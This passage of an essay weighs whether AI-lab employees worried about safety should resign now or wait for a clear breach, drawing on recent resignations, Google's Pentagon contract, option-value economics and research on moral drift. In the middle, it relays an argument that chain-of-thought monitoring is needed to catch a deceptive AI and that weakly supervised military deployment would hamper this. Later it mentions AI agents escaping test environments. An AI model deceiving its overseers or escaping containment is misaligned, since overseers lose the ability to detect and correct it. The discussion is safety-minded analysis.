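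Coxon accepts part of this objection. He acknowledged that his resignation alone wouldn't slow the race and presented it as one more insider's voice, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. But he also challenged researchers who keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". The companies reason similarly. Marks wrote that they keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. Each researcher and company may be right that someone else would continue, but if they all act on that reasoning, none of them will stop.

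This suggests that resignations matter more when there are many of them, though it doesn't show that any single one will change much. Coxon claims that the companies talk about slowing down because they want to prevent a mass exodus. He offered no internal evidence, but Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the rising concern that had produced the July letter. The people who signed that letter were still employees, so the episode is better evidence for acting together than for leaving. Coxon's own appeal fits either course, since he asked researchers to "call for different conditions" and didn't explicitly tell them to quit.

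Some people have a reason to leave even if someone else would replace them. Coxon's first thought was that he couldn't be part of this any more, and a person can refuse to do work they believe is wrong even if a colleague will do it instead. That is a good reason to stop the work, but a researcher who could move to a safety team might be able to do so without resigning.

### Will a person who waits still be willing to leave?

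Someone who decides to wait for a breach may be less willing to leave when one happens than they are today. By then they may have a more senior job, more friends at the company and more money tied up in it.

Coxon's finances give a small example of how this might happen. He gave up Anthropic equity he didn't yet own. When the political scientist Rob Reich asked him at Stanford why he hadn't also given up his OpenAI shares, he agreed that they were "blood money" but said that he liked money. People on social media ridiculed him, and within days he committed to donating the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. He seems to have found it easier to give up shares he was due to receive than shares he already had. This is only one case, and he hasn't disclosed what the OpenAI shares are worth, so the two sums may have been very different.

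Financial incentives don't always favor the same choice. Resigning costs an employee less once their shares have vested, but owning those shares gives them a reason to want the company to do well, and they may have more shares due the following year.

People may also talk themselves into staying. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. Some competitor will always be doing something alarming, so an employee who accepts that argument this month can use it again next month. For judging how often people do this, experiments on drift are better evidence than anecdotes.

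Coxon's history doesn't fit the argument very well. He worked at the two companies for about three years and became more willing to leave over time. He first tried an employer with a better reputation, and because he had worked at both, he could say with some authority that the problem wasn't confined to OpenAI. He couldn't have made that comparison if he had resigned from OpenAI at his first serious doubt.

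A person can also have a good reason to become less willing to leave, such as learning that the company's safeguards are stronger than they had feared. It is hard for them to tell this apart from giving in, because in both cases they sincerely believe that staying has become reasonable. An employee who is worried about money can keep their living costs low enough to manage without the salary or shares. That makes it possible to leave later, but it won't help them notice if their reasons for staying have become excuses.

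## What is the case for waiting until a line is clearly crossed?

Some people have good reasons to stay. An insider who waits until the company does something specific can cite it as their reason for leaving. Until then, they may be able to prevent it, and they may also find out that their concerns were mistaken.

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use", without the companies' own limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Alex Turner, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tells the story in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). In the last week of February the Pentagon gave Anthropic two days to drop such limits from an existing contract. An Anthropic employee who resigned that Wednesday, certain that the company would give in, would have been proved wrong on Thursday, when Anthropic indicated that it would keep the limits.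 President Trump then announced that the Department of Defense would stop working with Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). Google came under similar pressure and signed a deal two months later. In February it was hard to tell which company would give in.

Once Google had signed, outsiders could check its critics' claims. Under the terms quoted in the press, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust the safety settings and filters on request. The contract includes a statement that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, as NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company* also notes. Turner objects that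 "should not" binds nobody. Readers can compare his objection with the wording and decide for themselves, which they can't do with Mrinank Sharma's letter.

Even a specific act may not be a clear breach. Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its published AI principles in February 2025, fourteen months before the deal, so the deal didn't break them. Turner therefore appeals to older promises, including one from 2014. According to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google that year on the condition that its technology would never serve military or intelligence purposes. Turner was already working at Google DeepMind when Google dropped the bans, and he stayed, though someone with his views could have resigned over that change.

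### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner's campaign began with immigration enforcement. After federal agents killed two people in January 2026, he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the Department of Homeland Security. On 9 February he wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. At Dean's suggestion, he emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with him in March. In February Turner also came to believe that Google would probably sign a military deal, and he began to think about leaving.

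On 26 February, the day after he read about the ultimatum to Anthropic, Turner urged colleagues in an internal discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 people reacted with hearts. He privately asked them to sign a petition calling on Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed the same lines. Turner counts about 250 signatures within a day or two. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* says the New York Times reported more than 100. The Times' reporters may have seen an earlier version. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that a separate open letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI by that Thursday evening.

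Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court in early March. Turner signed an amicus brief, which gives a court an outside view of a case, and says he was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind. He also approached Dean, who signed even though Google had stayed silent. On 18 March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. The signatures on the brief had added to their concern that it might back out again.

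Turner had meanwhile used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for terms that Google could offer the Pentagon. It had two main standards:

- Google's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless people had appropriate control over each use of force.
- Nobody could use it to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who weren't already subjects of an investigation.

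Seven senior employees would advise on contracts. Google's leaders could overrule them, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all its AI staff. If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memos behind each intended use and decline any use that failed its own standards.

Turner discussed the proposal with Dean over lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the advisory group, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Members of their team liked the proposal but told Turner he wouldn't hear back for months. The two senior staff never gave him an assessment.

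Throughout March, senior managers had assured Turner that Google wouldn't accept such a deal. He didn't believe them, and wrote a memo explaining why Google was likely to give in. In late April he joined more than 600 employees in asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified work. According to Quartz (2026), they argued that harmful uses could otherwise occur without Google knowing about them or being able to stop them. Turner thought refusing all classified work was the wrong line to draw, but better than no line.

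The press reported the deal on 27 April. Turner heard about it in a group chat, and says Google never announced it internally. He left on 9 June and published his account on 15 July. He writes that he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed, so the deal seems to have hastened a departure he was already considering.

### Does a military contract matter for AI safety?

Turner left over military use and surveillance rather than the risk of extinction, but he argues that the deal also makes it harder to catch a dangerous AI. Before releasing a very advanced system, a developer should be able to explain why it won't cause a catastrophe. Turner thinks any credible explanation from Google DeepMind would rely heavily on monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Though imperfect, this record is one of the best ways to detect an AI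 that is deceiving people.

But somebody with the right training has to read the record. Turner expects the Pentagon to run Gemini in secure data centres that send nothing back to Google, so Google's specialists couldn't monitor it. The military wouldn't by default have specialists of its own. An AI with harmful goals would be weakly supervised there, and close to powerful decision-makers and infrastructure.

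The argument depends on how the Pentagon runs the system, and Turner says he is partly guessing. Google's management told staff that the arrangement gives access to its commercial models, including on Google's own infrastructure. Turner hopes the military will train people to do the monitoring, which would remove much of the danger he describes. But Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, shares Turner's concern about oversight. He says that Google appears to have little ability to track its systems after handing them over, and that current models are "not robust enough" for such uses, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

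If Turner is right, an employee who worries only about losing control of AI also had a reason to care about this contract. That reason is weaker than the one about weapons, because it concerns what a more capable and deceptive model might do later.

### What did Turner gain by waiting?

Turner says his campaign made the Pentagon more hesitant. The New York Times report partly supports him, but its sources were unnamed, and some officials already distrusted Google because of events in 2018. Google signed the deal less than six weeks after the report appeared. The brief may have delayed the deal, but nothing suggests it improved the terms.

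The campaign also produced a detailed record. Turner has published a general version of his proposal that employees of any AI company could use, and he can say when and to whom he offered an alternative. Had he resigned in February, Google could have replied that he was objecting to a deal it hadn't made and that nobody had suggested anything better.

He obtained no binding terms. He describes Google's restrictions as even weaker than OpenAI's, and close to the worst he had imagined. He also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal if Google had adopted it. He hoped Google would then walk away, perhaps with OpenAI and Anthropic.

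If Turner had left in February, he would have lost most of the campaign. He found the people who signed the petition through an internal channel, and he met Dean as a colleague. The brief would probably have had fewer signatures and might have lacked Dean's, although an outside organiser had also encouraged Turner to approach him. But the contract would almost certainly have been the same.

If Turner had resigned in February, public criticism might still have influenced Google's decision, because Google hadn't yet signed the deal and the Anthropic dispute was in the news. He avoided the media throughout his campaign, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from inside, and his public account came eleven weeks after the deal. But he had estimated that Google wouldn't care if 100 research engineers quit, and it seems unlikely that losing one research scientist would have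 changed the decision. He probably lost little by waiting, and he gained a much stronger case to present.

Waiting also had little downside for Turner. He worked on safety, so staying until June didn't mean spending four more months making models more capable. That was Jacob Coxon's job, so the same wait would have been worse by Coxon's own standards.

Much of this history comes from Turner alone. He says he never quotes private conversations without permission, and that readers should therefore give less weight to his descriptions of them. Business Insider also looked into his story, and Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* summarizes Business Insider's findings.

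| Turner's claim | Support beyond his word |
|---|---|
| About 250 colleagues signed the petition | The New York Times reported more than 100 |
| The brief made Pentagon officials more hesitant | Unnamed sources in the New York Times |
| Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't sign | None |
| Several senior employees would have backed Dean if he had confronted Pichai | None |
| Hassabis wanted an evaluation of the proposal, and senior staff never gave one | None; Google told Business Insider that it was receptive to Turner's ideas |
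| Hassabis claimed that Google's principles hadn't changed | A published interview; Business Insider saw the message in which Turner challenged this |
| The limits in the contract aren't binding | Press reports that quote the contract |

Turner's most serious charge is that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, and evidently didn't try. Turner infers that Dean made no threat from the lack of binding limits in the contract, but this assumes a threat would have worked. Pichai clearly valued Dean and three of his colleagues, since he held several meetings in the summer to persuade them not to leave to start their own company. But that doesn't show he would have refused the Pentagon to keep his chief scientist.

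### Can staff act together at the decisive moment?

The 2018 protest, after which Google gave in, is the best precedent for staying in order to act with others. Former employees can join a protest, but only current employees can refuse to do the work. In 2026, about 600 of Google's roughly 195,000 employees signed the April letter, and Google went ahead. A few hundred signatures may not put much pressure on a company if the signers keep working as before.

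Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, stayed an extra year to organise her colleagues but decided that petitions weren't enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said (HR NEWS, *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*). She had stopped work herself the day after the Pentagon deal was announced, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). One engineer stopping work alone puts little pressure on a company of that size.

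Turner thought a large group would be too easy to break up. Google could offer the senior members a retention bonus of, say, $15 million, and if a few accepted, the others would lose confidence. The arithmetic supports this view. If ten people promise to quit and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping the promise, all ten will do so only about 35 percent of the time. This assumes they decide independently, but in practice each defection would make the next more likely.

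Turner therefore built his plan around Dean, whom Google would struggle to replace. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner wanted him to tell Pichai that he would leave if Google signed. A plan like this needs little coordination, but it fails if that one person declines.

Employees also have to recognise the decisive moment before it passes. The people who signed the April letter saw the deal coming, but they hadn't agreed what to do next when Pichai ignored them. In May, after the deal, staff at Google DeepMind called for union recognition. They wanted Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, as Paul reports in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*. Those demands might have carried more weight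 in March, when Google had something to lose by ignoring them and the Pentagon was already nervous.

The people who resigned over the Pentagon deal didn't leave together either. René Mayrhofer, a director working on the security of Google's Android software, resigned in June, around the time Turner left. Kirsch and Liguori followed in October, Liguori partly over Google's contracts with Israel. The deal was a visible event that all four could name as a reason, but Google had to handle their departures only one or two at a time, over several months.

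### Leike's breaking point

Jan Leike also argued from inside OpenAI before he left. In May 2024, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until the disagreement reached a "breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

Leike didn't identify the event that made him leave. OpenAI's unmet promise of 20 percent of its computing power would have been a good candidate, but his posts mentioned a shortage of computing power without citing the promise. He waited and still left with much the same complaint about priorities that he might have made months earlier. A long disagreement can end without a single act that seems worth resigning over, or the person may be too worn down by then to build a case around one. Turner had dates and documents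 partly because he had been running a campaign.

### Saving influence for a bigger moment

Senior people have another reason to wait, because threats to resign lose force when repeated. It can make sense for them to give way on one contract and save their influence for something worse. Turner partly agrees, acknowledging that even Google's chief scientist can't constantly get his way by threatening to quit.

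Hassabis has made a similar argument for staying close to Google's leadership. After he failed to get a more independent legal structure for DeepMind, he decided to build trust with Google instead. He told his biographer that this put him "at the table", where he could help decide safety issues when they came up.

Google's internal checks sometimes work. On 11 February 2026, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg saw records that referred to an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. Nobody has shown that Hassabis or anyone else used personal influence to bring about the withdrawal, but it is a reason not to assume that objecting from inside is always futile.

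Some people stay to steer the company, but Turner asks, "What steering?" He thinks the Pentagon deal may be the clearest red line that Gemini will ever face, and the employees who objected didn't win a single binding provision. He asks when their influence would achieve anything if it couldn't then. He admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Leaders who expect an even more dangerous decision later could also say that this was the wrong fight. But they would need some idea of what the right fight would look like, because otherwise they could say the same about every decision.

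His second reply concerns the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Stuart Russell, who chairs its steering committee, has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At the association's conference in Paris in February, Russell agreed to seek a statement supporting Anthropic, and the leadership promised to poll the members. The audience backed the idea almost unanimously in a show of hands, but the poll never took place. For the next two months Turner asked the interim director, Mark Nitzberg, for other help, including private introductions to decision-makers at Google, but received none.

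Saving influence could explain why Russell avoided a public fight with the US government. Turner argues that it can't explain refusing to help privately, which would have used up none of that influence. This is a good test of anyone who claims to be saving their influence, because they should still be willing to help when doing so uses little of it. Even an introduction puts some influence at risk, however, since whoever makes it is vouching for a person and a plan. Turner also accepts that busy people didn't owe him their time. The association's reasons, which are public only through him, included needing more time to draft a statement and wanting to improve its procedures first. Its silence is therefore weak evidence about why it didn't act, and it doesn't show that saving influence is a bad policy for someone inside a company.

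People can also lose their influence before they use it. By August 2026 Dean had left Google after 27 years to start a new company, though no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon deal. At the same time, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Hassabis still advises Pichai on AGI, so he has kept some of his influence. But less than four months after the deal, neither man held the job that had made him important to Turner's campaign.

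## How can leaving now be compared with waiting?

Waiting gave Turner a stronger case, but people who wait can also lose their influence before they use it. An insider can't know in advance which will happen to them. But economists have studied the similar problem of when a company should build a factory.

A company considering a new factory can build it now or later, but can't get its money back once it has built. It doesn't know how much the factory will earn, and it may find out if it waits. **Option value** is the value of postponing an irreversible choice like this until more is known.

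### Why a good investment can be worth postponing

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. For $800, a company can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

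If the company builds today, it spends $800 on a factory whose expected sales are worth $1,100 in today's money, so it gains $300. If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen. This plan is worth $386 today, even though the company loses a year's sales and has a 50% chance of never building. The freedom to wait is worth the difference, $86.

Dixit and Pindyck, whose 1994 book popularized this approach, define option value in the same way. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) restates their definition as the best someone can do if they may act now or later, minus the best they can do if they must act now or never.

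In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982; final version 1986), McDonald and Siegel ask how large the advantage of acting now should be before someone gives up the chance to wait. In their example, a government wants to build a canal through the Everglades, a national park in Florida. It can always build the canal later but can't restore the park afterwards, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

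In their formula, that margin depends on how unpredictable the benefits are. If the benefits have no trend, and the variance of their yearly changes equals the interest rate (2 percent in one example), the government should wait until the benefits are worth twice the cost.

McDonald and Siegel show that the same analysis applies to scrapping a project, which is more like leaving a job than building a factory is. An insider can't use the factor of two directly, because nobody can measure how much the value of a resignation varies from year to year. But the reasoning suggests that leaving today isn't justified if it looks only slightly better than never leaving.

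### Why only bad news matters

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that an investor should stop waiting and commit only if delay would cost more than the expected loss from a mistaken commitment, which is the probability of a mistake multiplied by its size.

This rule gives the same answer for the widget factory. By waiting, the company loses $100 of sales but saves about $73 in interest on the $800, so delay costs it about $27. If it builds today and the price falls, the mistake costs it about $227 in today's money. There is a one-half chance of that, so the expected cost of building today is about $114. This is much more than the cost of delay, so the company should wait. The difference between the unrounded figures is again about $86.

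The high price of $150 doesn't appear in this calculation. If it were $250, building today would be worth $800 and waiting $886, still a difference of $86. Economists call this the **bad news principle**, after the version of the paper Bernanke published in 1983. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that an investor collects the profits that follow good news whether they invested early or waited. Only what happens after bad news can make waiting the better choice.

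For an insider, resigning is the irreversible step, so bad news is anything that would make them regret having resigned. They might regret it if the company's safeguards turned out to work well. The possibility that the company is even more reckless than they feared isn't by itself a reason to wait, because in that case they would have been right to leave.

A clear breach complicates this, because a resignation over a breach may achieve much more than a resignation over a forecast, whereas a factory is no better for being built after good news than before it. Someone who left early may wish they had waited, even if they see the breach as proof that they were right about the company, because they can no longer resign over it.

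### When waiting gains little

According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, option value exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn more.

McDonald and Siegel point out that a company would gain nothing by waiting if it could always recover the cost of its factory. Similarly, a researcher has less to lose by leaving now if they could return to the same job, or move to an equally prominent one and resign from that.

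Bernanke notes that uncertainty is a reason to wait only if it will be resolved soon. An insider who doesn't know whether AI will cause human extinction may know little more in a year. But one who is unsure whether the company will keep a particular promise about testing may find out at the next launch.

How much someone learns by waiting also depends on how much they have already seen. Bernanke represents an investor's beliefs as an urn of black and white marbles, and each new observation adds one marble. Suppose an insider adds a white marble whenever the company behaves well and a black one whenever it behaves badly, and their trust in the company is the share of marbles that are white. A new employee with three white marbles out of four has 75 percent trust, and one black marble reduces it to 60 percent. A veteran with 30 white marbles out of 40 has the same trust, but one black marble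 reduces it only to about 73 percent. The new employee has more to learn from another year, unless the company has changed so much that the veteran's experience is out of date.

An insider can also lose more by waiting than they gain. McDonald and Siegel calculate that if the benefits of an investment tend to fall by 5 percent a year, an investor should act once the benefits are about 1.2 times the cost, rather than twice. If they tend to fall by 25 percent a year, the threshold is only 1.04 times the cost. If Coxon is right about how little time is left, the value of a warning is probably falling by more than 25 percent a year, and an insider has little reason to wait for a slightly better moment.

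Staying may not be fully reversible either. The government that postpones the canal still has the park, but an insider who spends another year making models more capable can't undo that work.

### A model with invented numbers

Option theory usually assumes that people who wait will choose well when the time comes. In the two-period model Traeger uses, the decision-maker learns the truth between the periods and then takes the better action. But an insider may not notice that the company has crossed their red line, or may notice and find a reason to stay. **Follow-through** means noticing that the company has crossed the line and then leaving.

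A simple model can include this risk. An insider can resign publicly today, or wait a year and resign if the company commits a clear breach. The model scores each outcome in points, with leaving quietly today set at zero. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Value of resigning publicly now | 40 |
| *p* | Chance of a clear breach during the year | 0.5 |
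| *r* | Chance of follow-through if there is a breach | 0.6 or 0.9 |
| *B* | Value of resigning over the breach | 100 |
| *D* | Harm of staying on regardless | 30 |
| *K* | Value of staying if no breach comes | 20 |
| *c* | Harm done by working in the meantime | 5 |

Leaving now is worth *A*. Waiting is worth

*p*[*rB* − (1 − *r*)*D*] + (1 − *p*)*K* − *c*.

The part in square brackets is the expected value if a breach occurs. The insider either resigns over it, which is worth *B*, or stays and does harm *D*. The next part covers the case where no breach occurs. In both cases, the insider does harm *c* by working during the year.

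Suppose *r* is 0.6. If a breach occurs, the insider can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 48 points. The chance of a breach is even, so this contributes 24 points to the value of waiting. The case without a breach contributes another 10, and subtracting 5 for the year's work leaves 29. Leaving now is worth 40, so the insider should leave now.

If *r* is 0.9, a breach is worth 87 points instead of 48, and waiting is worth 48.5. The insider should now wait, although nothing about the company has changed. Waiting is better than leaving whenever

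*r* > [*A* + *c* + *pD* − (1 − *p*)*K*] / [*p*(*B* + *D*)],

which with these numbers is 50/65, or about 0.77.

| Chance of follow-through | Waiting, if *B* = 100 | Waiting, if *B* = 50 | Leaving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 29 | 14 | 40 |
| 0.77 | about 40 | about 21 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 48.5 | 26 | 40 |
| 1 | 55 | 30 | 40 |

With perfect follow-through, the option to wait is worth 15 points (55 minus 40). At 0.9 it is worth 8.5, and at 0.6 it is worth nothing, because the insider does better by leaving at once.

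### What a red line is worth in the model

Suppose that setting a red line raises the probability that an insider follows through from 0.6 to 0.9. The value of waiting then rises by 19.5 points, from 29 to 48.5. But the red line itself is worth only 8.5 points, because without it the insider's better option would have been leaving immediately, which is worth 40 points.

This assumes that the insider knows how likely they are to follow through. Someone who believes their chance is 0.9 when it is 0.6 will wait, expecting 48.5 points, but get 29 on average. For them, a red line that raises their chance to 0.9 is worth the full 19.5 points. People who are confident that they would leave may therefore gain more from a red line than people who doubt it. Both probabilities are assumptions, and experiments would be needed to show whether red lines improve follow-through this much.

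A red line helps much less if breaches tend to be discovered too late. Suppose resigning over a breach is worth only 50 points, because the model is already in use or governments have no time to respond. Waiting is then worth at most 30, even for someone certain to follow through, so no red line can make it better than leaving now. With the other numbers unchanged, *B* has to be more than 70 for waiting to be worthwhile, even with perfect follow-through. An insider who fears a sudden loss of control should therefore worry more about finding out in time than about having the courage to leave.

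The comparison also depends on the insider's job. With follow-through at 0.9, waiting remains better as long as *c*, the harm done by the year's work, is less than 13.5 points. It might be that low for safety work like Turner's, but Coxon would have put it much higher for his work on making models more capable.

Waiting is also better only if a breach is fairly likely. At the same follow-through, the chance of a breach has to be above about 37 percent, and at a follow-through of 0.6, it has to be above about 89 percent. None of the fourteen public departures since 2023 listed earlier rested on a clear breach of a commitment, so 50 percent is probably too high an estimate of the chance of one within a year. If the chance is 20 percent, waiting is worth about 28 points even at a follow-through of 0.9. The low chance of a breach is a strong reason to leave early for someone who would resign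 only over a clear one.

### What the model leaves out

An insider who reaches the end of the year without a breach could still resign, but the model leaves out this option and counts them as staying, which scores 20 points. If resigning then scored 35 points, and the insider could be relied on to do it, waiting would be better than leaving now whenever the probability of resigning after a breach was above about 0.65. But someone who might not resign after a breach may be even less likely to resign without one.

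Many breaches are also unclear. An insider could decide to leave over a wider range of events, such as a military contract that breaks no promise. Suppose this raises the chance of a triggering event to 0.8 but lowers the value of resigning over it to 70. If the chance that the insider follows through is 0.9, waiting is worth 47 points, almost as much as before. But an ambiguous event is easier to explain away, and if the chance of following through drops to 0.75, waiting is worth only 35.

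The company may dismiss the insider before they can resign. McDonald and Siegel study a similar risk, that an investment opportunity suddenly becomes worthless, and find that it has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In their example, it is best to wait until the project is worth twice its cost before investing. Adding a risk of about 10 percent a year lowers that threshold to about 1.33 times the cost.

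The resignation model is also sensitive to the risk of dismissal. If dismissal wiped out everything the insider hoped to gain by waiting, a 16 percent chance of it would be enough to make leaving now the better choice, even with follow-through at 0.9. That assumption is too pessimistic, because dismissed people can still speak as far as their contracts allow. But they can no longer show their sincerity by giving up the job, and the company can call them disgruntled.

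An insider also can't settle on values for *A*, *B* and *K* without some idea of what their colleagues will do. Pindyck notes that a company may have to invest quickly to get ahead of a competitor. An insider whose colleague is about to resign might likewise want to go first, although earlier resignations don't seem to have made later ones less effective. The two might do better to leave together, which would increase the value of leaving now. If several worried colleagues have already left, staying may become more valuable, because fewer people remain to object.

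The model also puts everything on one scale. An insider may be comparing a small change in the risk of extinction with lost income for their family, loyalty to colleagues and the wish to have no part in something they think is wrong. They could score each of these, but a small change in the weight they give extinction could reverse the answer. Some people would refuse to continue whatever the total, so no value of *c* is right for them.

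## Do people drift into accepting what they once would have refused?

Waiting for the company to cross a red line makes sense only for an insider who is likely to resign when it does. Drift is one reason they might not, since someone who has slowly stopped minding what their company does won't feel that it has crossed a line.

A cook could come to serve four-day-old fish in several ways. Each delivery may have been only a little older than the last, so the cook never noticed a change. The kitchen may have received so much rotten fish that stale fish looked fresh by comparison. Or the cook may have served old fish once, under pressure, and then decided it must be all right, because otherwise they had done something wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on all three explanations, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests.

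### Small steps that escape notice

The best-known experiments on unnoticed small steps are in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). Participants saw pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with someone else's estimate of the amount, which they approved or rejected. They usually earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid better. But a computer checked one in ten estimates, and participants lost $5 if they had approved a checked estimate that was more than 10 percent off.

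For half the participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. The others saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. From then on, both groups judged the same inflated estimates.

| Study | Participants | What approvers were paid for | Approved after a slow rise | Approved after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | A share of approved estimates | 52% | 24% |
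| 2 | 74 | A share of approved estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 73 | A share of approved estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | 75 | A flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

At the end of Study 2, participants also made their own estimates and earned money for accuracy. Those who had seen the slow rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. If these figures are right, the slow rise slightly changed what people believed, but many who saw it also approved estimates they didn't believe.

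However, the figures may be wrong. Max Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study and that it didn't confirm the original results. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data.

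The Atlantic reports that Harvard's investigators concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025) reports that she lost her tenure in 2025, the first faculty member in Harvard's history to do so. The findings about other papers don't prove anything about the 2009 paper. But a failed replication led one of its two authors to disown it, so it shouldn't persuade anyone that people overlook gradual misconduct, though they may. Research on vision has found that people often miss gradual changes in what they see, but that is quite different from missing a gradual change in how a company tests its models.

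### A standard that moves with what people see

There is better evidence that people's standards depend on what they have seen recently. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. They analyzed data from 21 students. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200, and these students began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple.

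The students' standard moved even when the researchers told them that blue dots would become rarer, or offered them money to stay consistent. It also moved whether the blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly, so the effect doesn't depend on the change being too slow to notice.

In another of the seven studies, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific experiments. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

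The participants became stricter, which is the opposite of what people fear at an AI company. The fear corresponds to a version of the experiment in which blue dots became more common and participants called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. By analogy, an employee who has read five reports of AI agents escaping from test environments may dismiss a minor escape that would have alarmed them a year earlier. But Levari and colleagues tested this direction only with dots, not with ethical judgements.

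A later study reproduced the basic result but found that feedback reversed it. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment that analysed data from 51 people recruited online. Without feedback, participants called more dots blue as blue became rare, as in the 2018 study. When they were told after each dot whether they had been right, they called fewer dots blue. This is probably because most mistakes are false alarms when blue is rare, and people who are repeatedly told about their false alarms make fewer of them. David Levari worked on both papers, so the later study isn't a fully independent check, but the data from both are public.

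Feedback could therefore make safety staff less alert even if dangerous events are rare. Suppose a researcher flags ten suspicious test results in a year and her managers explain each time why the result was harmless. She will probably flag fewer the next year. That makes her better at her job if the explanations were correct, but if they were merely convenient, she has learned to miss real problems. In the experiments the feedback was always accurate, but at a company it may come from people who want to launch.

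### Justifying what one has already done

Taking part in something gives a person a reason to think it was acceptable. In *The slippery slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues call this moral disengagement, or persuading oneself that a moral standard doesn't apply to what one is doing. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* gives "No one got hurt" and "Everyone does it" as examples of the excuses people make.

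In one experiment, participants solved problems over three rounds and could cheat to earn more. In the first round, cheating earned 25 cents a problem, and 50 percent cheated. In the last round, it earned $2.50 a problem, and 60 percent cheated. Among people who had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30 percent did, according to the researchers' account, quoted by Big Think.

The higher pay alone could explain the rise from 50 to 60 percent. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (Reeck, 2025) also discusses a "cheat-at-the-end" effect, in which people cheat more when they are running out of chances. Neither explains why the two groups differed in the last round, since the pay and the timing were the same for both. But people who had cheated twice had learned that nobody would stop them, so they may have become bolder without changing their minds about whether cheating was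 wrong.

*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) proposes a process that doesn't require excuses. In the study, 80 adults advised a partner, played by an actor, about how much money was in a jar of pennies (Scientific American, *Liar, Liar*). The participants saw a larger picture of the jar for longer than the partner did, and in some conditions they could gain by giving bad advice. Their dishonesty grew over 60 jars, but only when they benefited from lying. When only the partner benefited, they still lied, but by a constant amount (PBS NewsHour, *Telling a lie makes way for the brain to keep lying*, 2016).

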